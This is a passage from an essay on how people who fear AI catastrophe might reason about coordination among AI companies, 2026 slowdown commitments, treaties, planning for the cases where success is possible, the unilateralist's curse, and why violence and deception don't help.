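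Integrity, by contrast, mostly gives people reasons to refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, someone else will take it and pursue the research more zealously. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams thought that judging only by results ignored how closely a person's actions are tied to the commitments that make up his life. An engineer who fears superintelligence and is offered a job helping to build it is in much the same position. She can refuse because she doesn't want to be one of the people who made it, even if her refusal slows nothing down. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem from how people can prevent a harm together, since someone could still have a reason not to help cause a harm that is certain to happen. Integrity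 could therefore matter even to a fatalist, though it would give her no reason to take up alignment research.

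## When the outcome depends on what people expect of each other

An engineer who refuses to work on superintelligence may not slow the project down, because someone else will take the job. If most of her colleagues refused too, the project would stall. So whether she has reason to refuse can depend on what she expects them to do. Companies and states racing each other face the same problem.

### Two kinds of race

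Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma: AI may be safer if they all slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits an assurance game equally well, which is much easier to escape. The table gives invented payoffs for a company with one rival.

| | The rival holds back | The rival goes ahead |
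|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Go ahead, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Go ahead, in an assurance game | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by going ahead whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival goes ahead. If both companies reason this way, they get 3 each when they could have had 4. Trust would not help, because a company that was certain its rival would hold back would still earn more by going ahead.

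The assurance game differs only in that going ahead alone is worth 3 instead of 5, so the company prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and going ahead is worth 3, so the company should hold back only if q is at least 75 percent. With two rivals who decide independently, and who must both hold back, each has to be at least 87 percent likely to do so, because 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.75. With five rivals the figure is 94 percent. But if all the rivals would follow the same leader, it is enough to be 75 percent confident that the leader will hold back.

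Companies make such choices more than once, which can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that stops holding back gains 1 now (5 instead of 4), but if its rival responds by doing the same, it loses 1 in every later round (3 instead of 4). Holding back is then the better choice if the company expects more than one further round. A pessimist can't rely on this, because whoever builds superintelligence first may leave nobody able to retaliate.

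Which game the companies are playing depends partly on what they believe about alignment. Someone who thinks a race would probably kill everyone should value going ahead at much less than 3. If it is worth only 1, she needs 25 percent confidence that her rival will hold back before she does the same. If superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, every outcome except joint restraint is worth 0, and she loses nothing by holding back. So believing that catastrophe is likely should make restraint easier. But a company leader who thinks alignment would go well in his own hands and badly in a rival's expects to gain by going ahead alone and to lose heavily by holding back alone.

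### How distrust confirms itself

Suppose two companies are in the assurance game and each thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to each of them, less than the 3 from going ahead. Both go ahead, and each concludes that it was right to doubt the other. If their preferences were the same but each thought the other was 80 percent likely to hold back, holding back would be worth 3.2. Both would hold back, and their trust would seem justified too.

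Two companies may both go ahead even if each would prefer joint restraint. Company A may be sure that company B would prefer joint restraint, but suspect that B doubts A. A should then expect B to go ahead as a precaution, and go ahead itself. A public commitment can help even if everyone already knew what the company wanted, because each rival then knows that the others have heard it too.

A forecast that nobody will hold back can be correct partly because people believe it. But in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would race no matter how much they trusted each other, so seeing them race isn't enough to tell which game they are in. Someone who is pessimistic about coordination needs to know whether rivals prefer to race or are racing only because they doubt each other, since reassurance can change their behaviour only in the second case.

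### Playing against a shared loss

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game modelled on climate change that Manfred Milinski and colleagues used in 2008 to study such choices. Six players each received 40 euros and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 euros, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

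An equal share of the target is 20 euros, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep 36 euros at a 10 percent risk, 20 at a 50 percent risk and 4 at a 90 percent risk. Players could therefore expect to keep more by ignoring the target when the risk was 10 percent, and more by reaching it when the risk was 90 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk, only about half of the groups reached the target.

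Even at a 90 percent risk, a player should pay her share only if she expects the others to pay enough. If the other five pay 100 euros, her 20 euros secure the target. If they pay less than 80, the group will miss the target even if she pays her entire 40. After every round, players could see what each of the others had paid. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players had paid almost everything success required and still faced the loss.

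*Resource heterogeneity* later repeated the 90 percent version and added games in which players started with between 20 and 60 euros. In those games, the poorer players carried an unfair share of the effort. In the game reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected things to go, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Real free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players were better able to keep contributing when their group had fallen behind. This is consistent with the idea that some people stop contributing because they doubt the others rather than because they are selfish.

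Milinski's players knew how much money was enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens without this knowledge in an experiment published in 2012. Groups of ten decided how many chips to contribute to prevent a catastrophe. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200. Cooperation largely succeeded when groups knew the threshold and collapsed when they didn't. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments, with catastrophe "all but guaranteed" when the threshold was uncertain.

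A simplified example shows why. Suppose catastrophe would cost each of the ten players 15 euros, and one more chip costs a player 1 euro. If she knows that the group is exactly one chip short, her chip saves her 15 euros. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers, her chip has a 1 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is worth 15 cents to her, so she keeps her euro, even though it is worth 1.50 euros to the ten players together. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, which is also how Barrett and Dannenberg explain their result.

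This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could take over. According to *Threshold uncertainty*, an uncertain threshold still encourages more cooperation than no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites studies that disagree about whether it helps to know at least the probabilities.

These games can't show how likely AI companies or states are to cooperate. The players risked small sums, and they had no reason to dispute the danger because the experimenters had told them what it was. Companies disagree about the danger, can hide much of what they do, and gain a lead over any rival that holds back. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or more afraid of being the only one to hold back, and a game played for 40 euros can't show which. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions, and they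 suggest that cooperation is easier when people agree on how much is enough and can tell each other what they intend.

### "If we do not build it, others will"

People who work at AI companies often defend themselves by saying that if they don't build superintelligence, others will. They usually also assume that their rivals will succeed just as soon whatever they themselves do. If every company reasons like this, each helps make the prediction true for the others. That doesn't refute the prediction, and in the assurance game a company with good reason to doubt that its rivals will hold back still shouldn't hold back alone. But the prediction could become false if enough companies changed their minds together.

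ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the assumption about speed. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn so much from American work. They can now train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and read about promising ideas. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

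These estimates are rough, but they make "others will do it anyway" a weak objection to a delay of some months, though it is a stronger objection to a long delay. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

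The argument also assumes that it is better for "us" to build AI first. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, relies on this assumption when he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. A pessimist who thinks nobody can yet align superintelligence can't use this argument, because she expects much the same result whoever builds it first.

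### Two treaties

States have sometimes solved problems like this. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped using nearly all of these chemicals. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first to sign did not have to cut back alone. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. They later set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

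Cheating was fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The problem was also easier than AI in other ways. Industry could develop substitutes, and no country expected to gain a decisive advantage over its enemies by producing CFCs.

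The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it. The American restraint was real, but it didn't reassure them because they couldn't check it.

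Like biological weapons, superintelligence might have military value. But companies currently train the most capable systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory. Inspectors could count the chips and measure each site's electricity use. They would find it harder to detect a training method that needed fewer chips, so an agreement based on counting chips might become less reliable over time.

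### Commitments and refusals in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI. Fortune reports that they wanted to be able to slow down if this became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

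The signatories wrote that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. Companies in an assurance game would say this, but so would companies in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to look responsible. Signing required little and committed nobody to slowing down. Still, each company could learn something about the others from the signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, wrote that the letter raised his hope of survival, partly because it showed how much support such a letter could get. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

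Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The other two are limits on the pace of AI progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, this was not an endorsement of the full plan.

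According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators by early December, and OpenAI had announced at least some form of them. Evaluators could let each company learn whether the others keep their promises, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. A company can let them in without falling far behind.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the training delay would postpone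 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

A delay that does little to postpone the danger could still show rivals that a company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but only if they can see the delay and believe the company gave something up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The delay is therefore weak evidence to a suspicious rival, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere.

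Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a common yardstick. A lower score means better predictions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, presents it as a possible basis for a coordinated slowdown, in which companies would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models.

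An agreed score would give companies a known limit to coordinate on, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players lacked when the threshold was uncertain. But companies still wouldn't know where the danger begins. They could go slightly over the limit without expecting certain disaster, so they would be tempted to do it. Reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki did not propose a first limit, and no binding agreement exists.

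Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance by companies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Governments have moved less. In September the United States and China agreed to hold what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).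 He answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and on minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither leader accepted a limit on how fast his country develops AI.

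Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that China opposed the move. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down alone. But they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep them behind. According to Alberto, Global Times described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

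If Trump means what he says about winning, he sees a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance from China would be enough to change his policy. He would first have to value winning less or fear the race more. Other American politicians may disagree with him. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### What one person can change

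A person who can't make others hold back can still offer to hold back if they do. In the assurance game, a company that holds back unconditionally gets 4 if its rival does too and 0 if it doesn't. A company that commits to hold back only once its rival is also bound gets 4 if the rival agrees and 3 if it doesn't, so it loses nothing by making the offer. Conditional commitments also work in a prisoner's dilemma if they are enforceable, because neither side can then get the 5 for defecting while the other holds back.

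Employees could use the same device. Suppose the researchers on a dangerous project each sign a promise to stop work, and an outsider keeps the names secret until half the team has signed. Those who were already willing to stop can then find out how many others were. The outsider has to be trustworthy, and the employer might still replace the researchers who signed, but fear of risking their jobs alone would no longer hold them back.

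The condition must have a realistic chance of being met. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same as a pledge that "never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. If five rivals each independently have a 90 percent chance of joining, a pledge that requires all five has a 59 percent chance of taking effect. If a slowdown by four would still be worthwhile, the pledge could require only four, which raises the chance to 92 percent.

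Employees can also change how much a company loses by showing restraint. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He benefits if people believe this, but it is plausible where companies compete for a small number of researchers. An engineer who refuses a job and explains why may therefore achieve more than one who refuses silently, even if someone else takes the job.

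A voter can support laws that change the payoffs for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for going ahead would reduce the payoff for going ahead alone from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 each company gets if both hold back. The payoff when both go ahead would fall from 3 to 1. The companies would then be in an assurance game, in which each needs only 50 percent confidence that the other will hold back to do the same. One vote is very unlikely to decide whether such a law passes, but its expected value can still be considerable, as with the presidential election.

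A signature on a public letter works by changing what companies expect of each other. If it helps to raise a company's confidence in its rivals from 74 to 76 percent, it changes what the company should do in the assurance game, but a rise from 30 to 40 percent does not yet change it. Outsiders rarely know how close a company is to the threshold, so a signatory is in much the same position as Kagan's customer at the butcher's. A chief scientist's signature will usually matter more than a new recruit's, because the chief scientist has more influence over what the company does next.

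A pessimist also affects expectations by talking about her pessimism. If she announces that no company will ever slow down, she gives anyone who believes her a reason not to try. She can give her honest estimate that a slowdown is unlikely and also say on what terms she would join one. Other people can't work out those terms from her forecast.

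## Planning for the cases in which success is still possible

A promise to join a slowdown matters only if enough other people might join too. A pessimist could reason the same way about everything she does. If nothing she does matters in most of the worlds she considers possible, she should choose as though she were in one where her actions do matter. A world here means one way things might be for all she knows, including how hard alignment is and how rival companies will behave.

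### Worlds that drop out of the comparison

Suppose she can't tell which of three worlds she is in. In the easy world, ordinary precautions are enough, and humanity survives whatever she does. In the hopeless world, humanity dies out whatever she does. In the middling world, her effort raises the chance of survival from 20 to 24 percent. As in the earlier example of dominance, she values survival at 100 units and would lose 0.5 by making the effort.

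| | Easy world (5%) | Middling world (25%) | Hopeless world (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without her effort | 100% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Survival with her effort | 100% | 24% | 0% | 11% |
| Gain from better odds, in units | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of the effort, in units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain, in units | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Each world contributes its probability multiplied by the difference her act makes there, so the gain in survival comes entirely from the middling world (0.25 × 4 = 1). A second project that took the same effort but added only three points there would be worse, whether the middling world had a probability of 25 percent or 2 percent. She can therefore choose between these two projects as if she were in the middling world, without knowing how likely it is.

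She can't assume she is in the middling world when she decides how much to sacrifice. If she were certain to be in it, the effort would be worth any sacrifice below 4 units. Overall the limit is 1 unit, because she makes the sacrifice in all three worlds and benefits in only one. Someone who ruins her health for alignment because she considers only the worlds where her work helps is ignoring most of the expected harm, which falls in the other worlds.

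She also has to check that her act makes no difference in the other worlds. A reckless project might add the same four points in the middling world but reduce the chance of survival in the easy world from 100 to 70 percent. Humanity's overall chance would then rise by 1 percentage point because of the middling world and fall by 1.5 because of the easy one. A pessimist may well overlook the easy world because she thinks it unlikely, but in this example it accounts for half of humanity's 10 percent chance of survival.

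### From a plan to a forecast

Choosing as though something were true is different from expecting it. Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence is 40 percent likely to be 15 years away and 60 percent likely to be three years away. A ten-year research project can help only in the first case, but it may still be her best option. Her mistake would be to start expecting 15 years because she chose that project. She might then tell a student that there is plenty of time for a doctorate, or turn down a month's work on a law that would help in either case. She can ignore the three-year case when choosing between two ten-year projects, since neither would finish in time, but not when advising the student or deciding whether to work on the law.

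She may also keep adding assumptions because her project needs them. She might assume that she has 15 years, that a company will adopt the result, that the method will carry over to stronger systems, that no rival will ignore it, and that governments will not interfere. If each of these five assumptions is 40 percent likely and they are independent, all five hold in 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, of cases. A plan that needs only one of them applies about 39 times as often, so a plan that needs all five must do about 39 times as much good where it applies to be worth as much. If the assumptions are correlated, so that each one after the first is 70 percent likely if the earlier ones hold, all five hold in about 10 percent of cases.

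In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky described a habit in which people meet an unpleasant fact, reason that they are doomed if it is true, and decide that they may as well assume it is false. He wrote that an expected-value argument could justify doing this at most once, and that people who do it usually lose count.

He also thinks they overrate their schemes. He wrote that in a field as unfamiliar as alignment, a scheme that looks certain to work even to him might have a 50 percent chance, and one that looks 40 percent likely has none. The second claim is too strong to take literally, since it would rule out almost any uncertain research. But even a modest correction has a large effect on a plan that depends on several assumptions. If the true probability of each of the five assumptions is 20 percent instead of 40, the chance that all five hold is about 1 in 3,000.

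His main objection is that if humanity survives at all, he expects it to be because people kept an accurate view of a bad situation and did sound work, so that they were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He doesn't expect a bet on someone's favourite scheme to save it. He gives no evidence for this, but a simple calculation shows why it could be true. Suppose ten pieces of luck could each open a way out, and each has a 1 percent chance of occurring. A scheme built around one of them, which works half the time if that luck comes, saves humanity in 0.5 percent of cases. General preparation, such as a skilled team that AI companies trust, might work only a tenth of the time but could use any of the ten, so it saves humanity in about 1 percent of cases, twice as many.

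### Playing to outs

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should raise the log odds of survival, but he objected to calling this dying with dignity. His alternative, playing to your outs, comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a possible future event that would let a losing player still win. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win the game and play so that she can use them, because limiting the damage usually only delays her defeat. If she has one draw left and 2 of the 40 cards in her deck would win, preparing for those two cards gives her a 5 percent chance of winning instead of none.

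Ladish's case is partly about motivation. "Dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who accept death, and he found the phrase depressing. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had damaged their motivation. Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than people making dangerous ones. His advice also doesn't require self-deception, because a good player knows she will probably lose and keeps looking for a way to win.

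He warned against relying on one clever scheme, but he also separated good assumptions from bad ones, which is better than banning them all. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and someone can reasonably work on one of them even if she doubts that the others will come together in time. If every route to survival requires some condition, assuming that it holds excludes only worlds in which no plan could succeed. But if she assumes that her own scheme will work, she also excludes worlds in which someone else's could have worked.

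Commenters on the essay noted that a card player knows her deck. Outside a game, a plan that looks like an out (a remaining way to win) may not be one, and a person may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. By playing to those few, she may ruin others without noticing. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he knew of none, but he was working on things that an out might require. He thought that playing to outs can mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

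Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, because they would often act at cross-purposes. For example, one group might try to alarm the public enough to win a legal halt, while another helps the most careful company keep its lead. Either plan alone might add four percentage points to the chance of survival, but the two together might add only one, because the public campaign makes the company distrust the group helping it. Whichever group starts second would then lower the chance of survival by three points while believing it was raising it by four.

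A third objection is that the narrowest win in a game is better than the best defeat, but that isn't always true in life. A drastic measure that causes a lot of suffering may be worth it if it adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but may not be if it adds only 0.02 points, even if no other option is better.

Ladish thinks his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. This is mostly right, since both men want to raise the odds of survival, and both reject comfortable assumptions and violence. Whether someone works better thinking about dignity or winning depends on their temperament, and they can find out by trying both. One commenter had needed a period of mourning but did not want that mood while doing daily tasks. Another preferred to face the likelihood of death early, so as not to panic for the first time when an opportunity came.

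Ladish and Yudkowsky do disagree about what to do when no out is in sight. Ladish would search for one, while Yudkowsky would do work that should be useful whatever turns up. One commenter compared Yudkowsky's approach to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are. The example with ten pieces of luck favours this approach as long as nobody can tell which one will come. If a search could identify it in advance, a plan built around it would be more useful.

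They also disagree about whether the greater danger is people making no plans, as Ladish believes, or making bad ones, as Yudkowsky does. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky on this point argued that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a slogan could inspire mostly good plans and still do harm through a few terrible ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This example is only partly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

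### Why desperation doesn't make an act work

Someone who believes humanity is otherwise doomed might conclude that lying, breaking the law or even violence can't make things worse. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), which found no clear trend of AI-related violence. In July, a judge had only just set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details had emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

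The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had written about human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an essay in which he asked, "do we just lay back and allow this thing to unfold?" The question leaves out every option between doing nothing and attacking someone. He had also posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, where a moderator warned him about calls for violence. PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "utterly indefensible".

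Low odds of survival do not make a harmful act more likely to succeed. Someone who gives humanity a 1 percent chance may feel that she has almost nothing to lose, since she can reduce that chance by at most one percentage point. But an act might have a 5 percent chance of making survival five times as likely and a 95 percent chance of making it half as likely. It would reduce a 1 percent chance of survival to 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725 percent and a 10 percent chance to 7.25 percent, a loss of more than a quarter in both cases. It would also injure people in every world, including those where humanity would have survived anyway.

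Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He compared such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which fails no matter how certain the parent is that the child will die. One reader objected that an attacker would not think the comparison applied to him, because he presumably believes that the head of an AI company speeds up the race. Yudkowsky answers that others would replace any executive or researcher, and that if one company failed, its rivals would buy the chips. He thinks that only a worldwide ban could prevent superintelligence, and that only states can impose one.

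An engineer who refuses a job can change what people expect of each other, even if someone else takes it. An attack also changes expectations, but for the worse, because executives and politicians who feel threatened have less reason to trust the people asking them for restraint.

Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a treaty against superintelligence, by force if necessary, with a conventional air strike on an illegal data centre as the last resort. He distinguishes this from an individual's attack because people can know the law in advance and avoid punishment by obeying it. Some readers replied that states also use force unpredictably, and that violent revolutions have succeeded. One reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. Another suspected that such research is biased because successful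 movements play down their violence. This dispute matters little for AI, since even a successful revolution in one country would not stop development in others.

Mowshowitz holds in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. On this view, the odds of survival don't affect whether someone may attack another person. Someone who judges acts only by their results could reply with an imaginary case in which she knows for certain that only one terrible act will save everyone. Nobody has that certainty about AI, where experts disagree even about which research helps.

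Deception looks less drastic, and a pessimist might exaggerate a danger to get a law passed or hide her pessimism to keep her donors. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that if good people lied, others could no longer learn anything from what they said. If an unexpected opportunity appears, people will have to agree quickly on how to use it, and anyone who has caught her lying will have reason to ignore her. A known liar also can't credibly make the conditional promises that help rivals hold back together.

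### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful and well-meaning person can do harm when many others could take the same step. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of mid-nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released some, believing that a few would do little harm, and they multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

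Their model has several people who each want to take a step only if it would benefit everyone. Let the step's true value be −1, so that nobody should take it, and let each person's estimate differ from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, but each person has about a 16 percent chance of judging the step to be good. If N people judge independently and any of them can act alone:

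Chance that someone takes the step = 1 − 0.84ᴺ

The chance that someone takes the harmful step is about 50 percent with four people, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty. The step becomes likely because only one person has to overrate it for it to happen, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

Many thousands of people now fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. If they all considered the same drastic act, the few most convinced of its value would probably carry it out, even if it were clearly harmful. A person who finds that almost everyone who shares her fears rejects her plan therefore has evidence that she has overrated it. If she is desperate, she can easily dismiss this evidence by telling herself that the others lack courage.

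Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can first share what they know and try to agree. If they can't communicate, each can estimate what the step is worth on the assumption that she rated it highest. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally likely at the outset, a person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when one other person could act, and above 1 when three others could. People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and at a conference the next year they settled on guidelines.

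The curse applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block a good plan. If a slowdown needs five companies to agree, and each has a 16 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will refuse. So the principle also counts against a company vetoing an agreement on its own judgement.

The model assumes that people make errors independently. Pessimists who read the same essays may make the same error, and then a vote among them won't correct it. Someone considering a drastic step should therefore also consult people who don't share her view of AI.

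A harder objection is that acting alone sometimes seems to have been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to it presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

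Ellsberg broke his employer's rules to give the public true information, and he left it to others to decide what to do about the war, so his case gives little support to violence or deception. An AI employee who discovers that her company is hiding a danger could have a similar reason to speak out, and she can often go to a regulator first. Leaking a method for building more powerful systems is different, because nobody can undo the leak and a single reckless company could be enough to misuse the method.

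## Whether hope or despair is the rational attitude

A pessimist who rejects desperate measures may still be in despair, and people in despair often stop trying. Whether her despair is reasonable depends on what despair is. Philosophers usually start by defining hope, which on the standard account means wanting something and believing that it is possible but not certain. Despair is then the loss of hope for something one still wants.

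If hope requires only wanting an outcome and thinking it possible, then anyone who wants humanity to survive and gives it a 5 percent chance is hoping, however miserable she is. Ariel Meirav objected in *The Nature of Hope* (2009) that two people can want the same thing and think it equally likely, yet differ in whether they hope for it. In the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, the prisoners Andy and Red both long to be free and both think escape very unlikely, but Andy hopes and Red despairs. Nguyen, in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, applies the objection to two people who equally want to limit global warming to 2°C and agree about the odds.

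### What separates hope from despair

Meirav's own answer is that a hopeful person sees whatever else the outcome depends on as good. Suppose two researchers both give humanity a 5 percent chance. One hopes because she trusts the people who run AI companies to do the right thing if they get the opportunity, while the other despairs because she thinks they are reckless. This is plausible as psychology, but if the character of these people affects the outcome, both researchers should have allowed for it in their 5 percent.

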